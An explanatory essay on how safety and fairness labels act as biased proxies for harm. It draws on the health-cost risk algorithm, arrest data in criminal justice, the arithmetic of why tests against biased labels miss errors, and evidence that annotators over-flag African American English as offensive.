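# When safety labels are biased proxies for harm

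## What does it mean for a label to be a biased proxy for harm?

A safety label is a recorded judgement that a text, an image, a request or an AI model's response is harmful or harmless. Developers train filters on these labels and use them to test whether a model behaves safely. But they care about harm itself, meaning the injury or loss that the label should indicate, whether or not anyone recorded it. Hardly anyone measures harm directly, so developers use the label as a proxy. If the labelling process produces more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, the proxy is biased, and a system can match every label and still misjudge harm. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study how automated decisions treat different groups, found the same problem earlier in medicine and criminal justice. One of their best-documented cases concerns the cost of health care.

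Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

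Cost was a reasonable thing to predict. Sick people usually cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. But the stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, so Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with the same score were equally sick. Writing *H* for health and *R* for the risk score, an unbiased score would satisfy

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White],

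meaning that at any given score the average health of the two groups is the same. It was not. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia pointed the same way.

By contrast, the algorithm showed little racial bias in predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and inflexible jobs, and to distrust and discrimination in dealings with doctors. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Average costs would not have revealed this,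 because Black patients in the sample were a good deal sicker and cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

The researchers simulated a selection without the disparity by swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure depends on the patients' actual illnesses, which no forecaster has in advance. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, the top-risk group was 14.1% Black for the algorithm that predicted cost and 26.7% Black for the one that predicted chronic conditions. Changing the label nearly doubled the share but did not raise it to the simulated figure.

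The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same fault. It then worked with the researchers to change the label to a mixture of health and cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. This reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores, their measure of bias, by 84%.

### Arrests and crime

Courts use risk assessment tools to help decide whom to release before trial or on parole. Judges want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but only some crimes are recorded, so the tools predict recorded events such as arrests. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) quote the definition of reoffending behind COMPAS, a much-studied American tool: "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years."

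Racial differences in police records of drug offences do not match racial differences in drug use. Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, divided the rate of marijuana incidents in police records by the rate of marijuana use that people reported in a national survey. In about 70% of some 2,080 counties, this enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people as for White people. When the researchers replaced days of use with days on which people bought marijuana in public, the share of counties with a ratio above two fell to just over a quarter. In an earlier analysis, *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use*, Black respondents made up 13% of cannabis users but made 24% of purchases, close to their 23% share of the drug arrests that users reported.

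So the size of the bias depends on what counts as the offence. If the offence is using the drug, then buying it outdoors from a stranger only makes the offence easier to detect, and arrests overstate Black offending considerably. If every purchase counts as an offence, arrests overstate it by much less, and on the older figures hardly at all. Arrest data can't settle which definition to use, because that depends on what the arrests are supposed to measure.

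Many researchers use arrests for violent crime as a less biased proxy for offending, reasoning that police have less discretion there. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked this against police records from 16 US states for 2007 to 2016, keeping incidents with one offender and one victim. In robberies, police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was White (36%) than when the offender was Black (19%). The same was true of aggravated assault (62% and 44%) and simple assault (57% and 43%). The differences were small for murder and rape.

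Geography explains most of this. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in Nashville. Black people made up 89% of simple assault offenders in the Memphis data and 57% in the Nashville data. Within each city police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but half of Tennessee's recorded simple assaults by Black offenders happened in Memphis, compared with 5% of those by White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that arrest rates in such places may be low because police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police cooperate less. Either way, a tool trained on re-arrests across the state would underestimate reoffending among people like those in Memphis.

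The same proxy can therefore overstate a group's offending for one offence and understate it for another. Adjusting assault arrests on the assumption that they overstate Black offending could make the error worse. This evidence also covers only crimes the police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to them.

### Construct, proxy, noise and bias

Jacobs and Wallach brought social scientists' vocabulary for this problem into the fairness literature. A construct, such as health need, the risk of reoffending or the toxicity of a comment, is something of interest that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. A proxy is the observable thing used in its place. When the proxy is an outcome in a dataset that a model learns to predict, as cost was in the hospital, it is called a proxy label. Anyone who uses a proxy also adopts a measurement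 model, which is an assumption about how the proxy and the construct are connected. Very often the assumption is that they are identical, and it goes unstated. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of AI predictions and found that 66 treated the two as equivalent.

Jacobs and Wallach's simplest example is height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

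measured height = true height + error.

If errors in measuring height are as likely to be high as low, the average of many measurements approaches the truth. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by a larger amount. Averaging a million profiles doesn't remove that difference between their errors.

Label noise is any error in a label, including error that affects everyone equally. Label bias is error whose rate or direction differs systematically between groups. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses "label bias" more broadly, for any case in which the recorded outcome measures the true one with error. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two kinds of error call for different remedies. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*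 (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that fails on women, and fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a hiring model trained on managers' ratings that undervalue women. Collecting more ratings of women doesn't improve the model, because the new ratings undervalue them in the same way.

A label that can only be "harmful" or "harmless" can be wrong in two ways. It can mark harmless content as harmful, which is over-flagging, or harmful content as harmless, which is under-detection. A labelling process can over-flag for one group and under-detect for another while its overall error rate looks modest.

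Measurement theory also distinguishes reliability from validity, which people often confuse. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is much easier to demonstrate. Agreement between measurements can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach observe that COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with scores from other tools that rely on arrests, since all of them would share the same defect. Two toxicity filters could agree for the same reason if their makers labelled their data in the same way.

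### How a safety label is made

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) lists offensive-language labels, a kind of safety label, alongside re-arrest and health costs as places where label bias is a known concern. A hospital bill arises from treatment, whereas a safety label exists only because an annotator set out to judge a text. Guerdan and colleagues treat annotators as the measuring instrument that links a construct such as toxicity to the label in the dataset.

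Several decisions lie between the harm and the finished filter, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, supply a good framework for following them. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. This starts as a broad idea, on which reasonable people differ, and somebody narrows it to an explicit definition, which for a safety label is the written policy. The policy has to name things an annotator can find in a text, such as comparing a social group to animals, a pattern the paper takes from earlier research. A rugby fan's post saying "the Welsh are absolute animals, what a match" fits that pattern but does no harm. A policy can also miss harm. In the paper's example, a hypothetical colleague points out that the listed patterns omit common slurs. These errors become label bias when the people who talk like the rugby fan, or the targets of the omitted slurs, belong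 disproportionately to one group.

Next, someone turns the policy into instructions for annotators, and the wording affects the labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that annotators label the same objects differently when the question is factual than when it is normative. "Does this post compare a group to animals?" is factual, and "Does this post break the rule against demeaning people?" is normative. A yes to the first doesn't settle the second. They also report a notable measurement error when developers train a model on factual labels and then use it to judge violations. Our rugby fan's post would be flagged under the first question but probably not under the second.

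Next, an individual annotator judges the text. Whoever runs the project has to choose between annotators such as linguists, members of the groups concerned and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay). Wallach and colleagues note that crowdworkers are probably the cheapest and may need the most training. They may also not know the dialect. Often the annotator sees the text without the surrounding conversation and must guess who is speaking and how they mean it. If those guesses are wrong more often for some groups of speakers, the error depends on group even before anyone combines the annotators' judgements.

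Aggregation turns several judgements into one label, commonly by majority vote. This works well against random slips. Suppose, though, that two annotators out of five recognise a phrase as a threat because people have used it against them, and the other three have never met it. The vote records "harmless". With the same mix of annotators it will do so each time the phrase appears, so that a procedure meant to remove noise fixes a bias in place. (Whether such a text has a single true label at all is a matter of dispute.)

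Finally, developers train a classifier on the labels, such as a guard model that sorts requests or responses into safe and unsafe. Labels in the form of human preferences can also train a reward model, which scores another model's responses during that model's training. The classifier adds its own errors, which developers can find by comparing its output with labels they held back. This comparison cannot reveal earlier errors, because the held-back labels contain them too. Guerdan and colleagues note that strong performance at this stage does not show that the predictions are valid for the outcome people care about. Errors can also pass from one model to the next when a developer uses the first model's verdicts to label data for the second, sometimes with a language model in place of an annotator (an LLM judge). *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) identifies semi-automated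 labels as especially likely to compound spurious biases.

Bias can also enter earlier, when someone chooses which texts to label. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factory workers who appear to make more mistakes than their colleagues because they are supervised more closely. Likewise, a platform that sends one community's posts for review more often will collect more "harmful" labels on that community's posts, even if its annotators are equally accurate for every community.

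### Where the analogy strains

The health case is persuasive because the researchers could check medical bills, the proxy, against diagnoses and blood tests, which were a better though imperfect measure of illness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that medical data suffer from underdiagnosis because vulnerable people receive substandard care and face barriers to access. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap in illness at equal risk scores was wider than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

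Researchers have much less to check arrests against. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues say it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to estimate true offending directly, and they had to simulate it for their own study of re-arrest. Criminologists have only partial checks, such as surveys that ask people what drugs they used or whether anyone attacked them. Safety labels are more like arrests than hospital bills in this respect, and in most cases they are even harder to check, because no one routinely surveys the people injured by a given post or chatbot answer.

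A deeper difference is that the harm in a sentence depends partly on who says it and who hears it, while a blood test means much the same whoever reads it and an assault either took place or did not. *COBRA Frames* (2023), a scheme for describing offensive statements, therefore records the situation and the identities of the speaker and listener alongside the words. Anyone who labels the words alone must assume a typical speaker and listener, so the label will be wrong more often for people who are unlike them.

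Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much an answer's safety depends on the user. They collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a detailed profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, chronic illness and little support. For users with few vulnerabilities, they scored 5 to 6.

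The study is exploratory, so its numbers are tentative. The researchers did not validate the judge against human experts, and a language model told that a patient is poor and isolated may give any answer a lower score, however dangerous the answer actually is. The drop appeared for all three chatbots and in both subjects, so a quirk of one chatbot is unlikely to be the cause, but a quirk of the judge could be. If the direction of the effect is right, labels written with an average user in mind miss some of the harm to vulnerable people. The error then affects the people who receive the answer, and an annotator who sees only the answer cannot tell who they are.

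## Why do ordinary tests miss a biased label?

Testing a safety classifier on held-out labels can't reveal errors that those labels share with the training data. Repeating the test for each group to check fairness doesn't reveal them either.

Let *Y*∗ be 1 if a message is truly harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let *Y* be 1 if annotators labelled it harmful and 0 if they didn't, and let *A* be the group its writer belongs to. Nobody records *Y*∗. Within a group, write *h* for the harm rate, meaning the share of messages that are harmful. Write *m* for the miss rate, the share of harmful messages that annotators label harmless, and *f* for the false-flag rate, the share of harmless messages that they label harmful. The share of the group's messages that annotators flag is then

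P(*Y* = 1 | *A*) = (1 − *m*)*h* + *f*(1 − *h*).

The first term is the harm they catch, and the second is the harmless messages they flag. The label is biased if *m* or *f* differs between groups.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of what users saw. It compares those labels with the written policy as experts apply it, which isn't quite harm, but the same arithmetic applies. When violations are rare, the second term, which counts harmless views wrongly flagged, can make up much of the flagged share. If one view in a thousand breaks a rule, and the model wrongly flags one harmless view in a thousand, about half of its flags are mistakes. So for rare harms, a difference between two groups' flagged shares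 may be mostly a difference in *f*.

### Two groups with the same amount of harm

Suppose two groups each post 100 harmful messages and 900 harmless ones. Annotators flag 90% of Group 1's harmful messages and 5% of its harmless ones, for a total of 90 + 45 = 135 flags. They flag 70% of Group 2's harmful messages and 15% of its harmless ones, for a total of 70 + 135 = 205. A developer then trains a classifier that copies these labels perfectly.

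| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 135 | 205 |
| Accuracy against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| False-positive rate against the labels | 0% | 0% |
| Real false-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Real miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| Flagged messages that are really harmful | 67% | 34% |

The classifier makes no errors when scored against the labels, so it appears to treat the two groups identically. But it actually flags harmless messages three times as often in Group 2 as in Group 1, and it misses three times as much harm in Group 2.

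The flag counts do differ between the groups, but the difference is easy to misread. If the annotators never made mistakes, 135 and 205 flags would mean harm rates of 13.5% and 20.5%. If they were as accurate on Group 2 as on Group 1, Group 2's harm rate would be 18.2%. The counts fit these explanations as well as the true one, because each group's single count depends on three unknowns: the harm rate, the share of harmful messages caught, and the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged. Equal counts wouldn't show that the annotators were equally accurate, either. In a third group with 100 harmful messages out of 1,000, annotators who caught only 45 and wrongly flagged 90 others would also produce 135 flags.

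The same test penalises a classifier for identifying harm correctly. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 harmful messages in each group. Measured against the labels, its accuracy would be 94.5% for Group 1 and 83.5% for Group 2, and it would seem to miss a third of the harm in Group 1 and two-thirds in Group 2. A developer choosing between the two classifiers would reject the perfect one because it scored worse on accuracy and fairness.

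Medical researchers have long had this problem with diagnostic tests. When they compare a new test with an imperfect reference test, they learn only how often the two disagree, which gives the new test's "apparent" error rates. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) works out which true error rates remain possible. It cites a 1988 warning against comparing two tests that may be wrong about the same patients. A classifier trained on annotators' labels is close to the extreme case, because developers test it against the same reference it learned from.

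### How wrong can the measured error rates be?

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) ask how much label error would overturn a conclusion about fairness. In their case, *Y*∗ is reoffending and *Y* is rearrest. Their main analysis allows for people who reoffend without being rearrested ("hidden recidivists"), but assumes that everyone who is rearrested did reoffend.

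Let *p*₀₁ be the share of a group that has label 0 (no rearrest) and prediction 1 (high risk), and define *p*₀₀, *p*₁₀ and *p*₁₁ in the same way, with the label first. Let α be the share of the group who are hidden recidivists. Some of them, α₁, have high-risk ratings and the rest, α₀, have low-risk ratings. To get the true error rates, move the hidden recidivists from the people who didn't reoffend to the people who did:

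FPR∗ = (*p*₀₁ − α₁) / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ − α)

FNR∗ = (*p*₁₀ + α₀) / (*p*₁₀ + *p*₁₁ + α)

FPR∗ is the true false-positive rate and FNR∗ the true false-negative rate. Nobody knows how the hidden recidivists divide between high and low ratings, but α₁ must lie between 0 and α. Putting in those two extremes gives the bounds:

(*p*₀₁ − α) / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR∗ ≤ *p*₀₁ / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ − α)

*p*₁₀ / (*p*₁₀ + *p*₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR∗ ≤ (*p*₁₀ + α) / (*p*₁₀ + *p*₁₁ + α)

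The true share of high-risk ratings that are correct is at least as high as the measured share, because a correct high-risk rating is counted as a false alarm when the person's reoffending goes unrecorded.

Fogliato and colleagues applied this to COMPAS. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that the tool produced more false positives and fewer false negatives for Black defendants than for White defendants. A popular reply was that these gaps came from Black defendants' higher rearrest rate and would disappear if the two groups reoffended at equal rates. To test this, the researchers assumed that rearrests captured all reoffending by Black defendants, but that 12% of White defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, which makes the reoffence rates equal. The gaps grew for most ways of dividing those White defendants between high and low ratings.

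In the arrest data, White defendants had a false-positive rate of 23% and a false-negative rate of 48%. Some White defendants also reoffended without being arrested. The gap in false positives was no wider than it looked only if the true White rate was at least 23%, which requires that no more than 23% of these hidden recidivists had high-risk ratings. The gap in false negatives was no wider than it looked only if the true White rate was at most 48%, which requires that at least 52% of them had high-risk ratings. Both can't be true, so at least one of the gaps must have been wider than the arrest data suggested.

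Other measures were even less stable. One is the AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. The measured AUC for White defendants was about 0.69, but with 12% hidden recidivists the true value could be anything from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. COMPAS had also passed a calibration test, because Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates, but 20 hidden recidivists, all at score level 8, were enough to make it fail.

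Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. The researchers built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it failed the calibration test badly, appearing to overestimate the risk that White offenders would reoffend. But the tool could have been calibrated if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders had reoffended without being arrested. Those 1,001 people would be about 7% of all White reoffenders.

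These bounds are worst cases. The paper's simulations suggest that hidden recidivists would usually be scattered across the scores, so the true values probably lie well inside the bounds. The paper also calls its two simplifying assumptions (no false arrests, and no hidden recidivists among Black defendants) implausible, and extends the method to allow for hidden recidivists in both groups. The second assumption would be especially poor for assault, because the police records described earlier show that Black offenders were less likely to be arrested for it.

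### The same bounds for over-flagging

Annotators do make the mistake that the main analysis rules out, since they flag harmless messages. The argument works just as well in reverse. Suppose annotators catch all the harm but also flag some harmless messages, which make up a share β of everything the group posts. The classifier flags some of these too (β₁) and passes the rest (β₀). Correcting the table now means moving the wrongly flagged messages from the harmful side to the harmless side:

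FPR∗ = (*p*₀₁ + β₁) / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ + β)

With β₁ anywhere between 0 and β,

*p*₀₁ / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ + β) ≤ FPR∗ ≤ (*p*₀₁ + β) / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ + β)

The range is much narrower than this when the classifier imitates the annotators well. The classifier can't have rejected more wrong flags than flags in total, so β₀ is at most *p*₁₀, and β₁ is at least β − *p*₁₀. If the classifier agrees with nearly every flag, *p*₁₀ is tiny and the true rate must be near the top of the range.

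Suppose annotators flag 200 messages out of 1,000. The classifier flags 180 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, so its measured false-positive rate is 5% and its measured miss rate is 10%. If 100 of the annotators' flags were wrong, 900 messages are actually harmless, and the classifier repeated at least 80 of the annotators' mistakes. Its true false-positive rate is therefore between 120/900 and 140/900, or 13% to 16%, roughly three times the measured rate. Its true miss rate is between 0% and 20%. Even a classifier that agreed with every label would wrongly flag 11% of harmless messages.

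If annotators also miss harm, as they do in Group 2 above, the count of harmless messages needs both corrections. Nobody flagged 795 messages in that group. Subtracting the 30 that are harmful and adding the 135 harmless messages that were wrongly flagged gives 900 harmless messages. The classifier flags 135 of these, or 15%.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews et al., 2024) generalizes this analysis with a method that computes the bounds numerically and can combine several kinds of data problem. Across 14 standard datasets, demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that a classifier flags, was the most robust fairness measure. Measures of predictive parity, which compare how often the flags are right in each group, were the most fragile. Demographic parity is robust partly by definition, because it never uses the label and so label errors can't affect it. For the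 same reason, it can't distinguish wrong flags from flags on real harm, as the third group with 135 flags showed.

### Extra inputs can make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model all the information available can do damage when the model learns from a biased label. This is an exception to a common rule in machine learning, which is to include every input on the theory that useless ones do no damage.

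Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up that record there, so if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person has probably offended less. But police are more likely to arrest that person again. Using the neighbourhood as an input will therefore make a model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

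The general result compares a model with inputs *X* to a model with inputs *X* and *Z*, each of which predicts the label *Y* as well as its inputs allow. Adding *Z* changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

(E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y* | *X*, *Z*)]) − 2E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y*∗ | *X*)],

where *Ŷ* is the larger model's prediction. The part in brackets is the improvement in predicting the label. It is never negative, and here it counts as a cost, because the new input has moved the predictions and every movement adds error unless it follows the truth. The covariance measures how well it does so. If it is zero or negative, adding any input that changes the predictions makes them worse. For a single input with a linear effect, this happens when, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the truth in the other, or not correlated with the truth at all.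 A weak correlation in the right direction may not be enough either, since the covariance has to exceed half the cost.

For the two groups of messages, a model with no information about a message predicts a 17% chance of a flag, the average over both groups. Given the writer's group, it predicts 13.5% or 20.5%. The real chance of harm is 10% in both groups. Using the group therefore lowers the squared error on the labels by about 0.0012 and raises the squared error on harm by the same amount.

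How often this happens in practice is harder to establish. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues combined 25,918 real felony cases with simulated reoffending. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and hurt when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

Their health example is stronger because it uses a synthetic version of the hospital data from the health-cost study, and those data record patients' later illness. They trained models to predict cost with and without 22 of the 150 inputs, mainly past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases. It also enrolled more Black patients. A text filter is harder to fix this way because a writer's dialect is in the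 words themselves, so developers can't drop it as a separate input.

### Passing a fairness test on a biased label

The health-cost algorithm failed a condition that fairness researchers call sufficiency, which in that case means that patients with the same score are equally sick on average in each group. For a safety filter, it means that messages with the same score are harmful equally often in each group. The classifier that copies its labels satisfies sufficiency perfectly when it is judged against those labels, but fails when it is judged against harm, because 67% of the messages it flags in Group 1 are harmful, compared with 34% in Group 2.

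Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when a test on a proxy reveals anything about the truth. For a proxy that the true outcome helps to cause, as harm helps to cause a "harmful" label, they count it as unbiased if

P(*Y* | *Y*∗, *A*) = P(*Y* | *Y*∗).

A proxy is unbiased if, once you know whether a message is harmful, the writer's group doesn't help you guess its label. This is equivalent to *m* and *f* each being equal across groups. If a classifier violates sufficiency on an unbiased proxy, it also violates it on the true outcome. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real gap. With a biased proxy, a classifier that satisfies sufficiency on the proxy violates it on the true outcome, unless the various effects happen to cancel out.

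Simulations supported this. A model trained on a biased proxy looked fair when tested against that proxy but unfair when tested against the true outcome. Tests against two unbiased proxies also showed the unfairness, though less clearly with the noisier one.

Mhasawade and colleagues then tried the obvious fix on the synthetic hospital data. They trained a model to predict cost without using race, and found that at the 55th percentile, where doctors would start to consider a patient, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. A developer who believed cost was the right target would see this as unfair and might add race as an input. When the researchers did so, the gap in cost closed, but the gap in chronic conditions, which already disadvantaged Black patients, widened.

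They could see the damage because they had a second proxy, chronic conditions, which they assumed was unbiased. Their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy, and they leave open how to spot a biased proxy without one. Annotators' labels seldom come with anything comparable, unless somebody checks a sample of messages by a better method.

### More data from the mislabelled group

If a model does badly on one group, the usual advice is to collect more examples from that group. For the perfect detector above, that would mean sending more of Group 2's messages to the annotators who repeatedly mislabel them.

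*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares the effects of too few examples and wrong labels. The researchers altered the training data from seven public datasets, including census records and chest X-rays, in controlled ways and left the test data unchanged. They then measured the gap between groups in the true-positive rate, the share of real positives that a model finds. Removing members of the disadvantaged group, even all of them, made little difference in most datasets. Wrong labels widened the gap more. In the census data, changing 20% of women's "high income" labels to "low income" raised the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points. For the X-rays, changing 20% of women's positive diagnoses to negative raised it from 1 point to 9.

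The damage was greatest where the other inputs made it easy to guess a person's group. In the two datasets where guessing was hardest, even changing every positive label in the disadvantaged group had no statistically significant effect. This is worrying for text if dialect is easy to recognise.

With 20% of the labels changed, extra examples with bad labels seem to have brought little or no benefit. Leaving the disadvantaged group out of training produced a smaller gap than including it in six of eight comparisons, and the paper concludes that omitting the group may become preferable. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because in five of the six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The sixth, which compared married and unmarried people in the census data, already showed a smaller gap without the group before any labels were changed.

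*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* tracks a model as its training data grow. It uses 1,471 tweets, some of them in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. About ten crowdworkers had judged whether each tweet was offensive. As a reference standard, the researchers used older labels, decided by majority vote among workers told to consider context instead of reacting to particular words. To imitate a bad labelling process, they gave each tweet the judgement of whichever of its annotators had the largest gap in accuracy between AAE and other tweets. They trained the model on ten tweets, then repeatedly added the ten it was least sure about.

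The model initially did worse on non-AAE tweets when measured against the biased labels, and this gap shrank towards zero as the data grew, but when measured against the reference labels, it did worse on AAE tweets and the gap widened. Someone who saw only the first measurement would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged and concluded that more data was fixing the problem. Some data-collection algorithms use this kind of measurement to choose which group to sample from, so they would have collected more tweets from the wrong group.

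The biased labels also distorted the choice of method. The researchers compared five ways of choosing tweets to label. Picking the tweets the model was least sure about looked fairest when judged by the biased labels, but it may have been the least fair when judged by the reference labels.

The gaps were only a few percentage points, and the researchers built the biased labels as a worst case, so the effect should be weaker in a project with ordinary annotators. But crowdworkers also produced the reference labels. If those labels were also too harsh on AAE, the experiment understates the real gap.

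## Is harmless speech in some dialects labelled as toxic?

The evidence that annotators over-flag dialect is strongest for AAE, and most of it concerns tweets collected before 2019. Two studies published that year established the problem, but AAE tweets differ from other tweets in more than dialect, a weakness in both studies that later work has only partly fixed.

### The 2019 studies

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that many researchers were using to train hate speech detectors. The first, from 2017, contains about 25,000 tweets drawn from a Twitter search for terms in an online database of hate speech. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, from 2018, contains about 100,000 tweets. Five crowdworkers labelled each one as hateful, abusive, spam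 or none of these.

A statistical model estimated the probability that each tweet was in AAE. This probability correlated with the "offensive" label in the 2017 data (0.42) and the "abusive" label in the 2018 data (0.355). The correlations with the hate labels were much weaker (−0.057 and 0.141), so annotators seem to have treated AAE more as rude than as hateful.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The 2017 classifier marked as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive. For tweets in "white-aligned" English, meaning language typical of neighbourhoods with many White residents, the figure was 9%. The 2018 classifier wrongly labelled 26% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned ones "abusive". Among tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, it classified 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as none of these, compared with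 4.2% of the AAE ones.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) repeats the 46% figure, but the figure comes from a dataset that its creators built by searching for slurs, which doesn't represent how people ordinarily write AAE. The classifier got 46% of the non-offensive AAE tweets wrong, yet it agreed with annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets overall. Both figures can be true only if non-offensive tweets made up no more than about 12% of the AAE tweets, so annotators must have labelled at least about 88% of the AAE tweets offensive.

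The classifiers' scores for tweets that nobody had selected for offensiveness are better evidence. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the 2017 classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. No one had labelled these tweets, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

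In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of the same two datasets and three more. They then applied each classifier to tweets by users whose language was mostly AAE or mostly white-aligned. The table leaves out spam and three racism categories that the classifiers almost never predicted.

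| Who labelled the training tweets | Predicted class | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Activists, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Crowdworkers, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
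| Crowdworkers, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The gap appears in all five datasets, including the one labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists. Davidson and colleagues had expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racist speech, if anything, because White people often direct it at African Americans.

None of this proves that the labels are wrong. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* points out that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. If dataset creators search for slurs and swear words that are common in AAE, the AAE examples they collect will be unusually offensive, and a classifier may learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse. Davidson and colleagues suspect that this happened with the 2017 data. Finding out whether annotators were also at fault required testing them directly.

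### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets from the two crowdworker datasets. The first group had 110 workers, who saw only the tweet. The second had 143, who saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and the third had 81, who saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet.

Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of AAE tweets could be offensive to someone. This fell to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the author's likely race. The share they found offensive themselves fell from 26.9% to 23.2% with the dialect and 18.0% with the likely race, though the drop to 23.2% was not statistically significant. The tweets were the same in each condition, so between a fifth and a third of the judgments that a tweet could offend someone depended on not knowing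 the dialect or the author's likely race.

This is the most direct evidence of label bias in these datasets, but the instructions did not only name the dialect. They also told workers that certain words, including a form of the n-word, are considered harmless in AAE, and some workers may have followed that hint. Sap and colleagues mention that workers may also have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers who gave their race were White.

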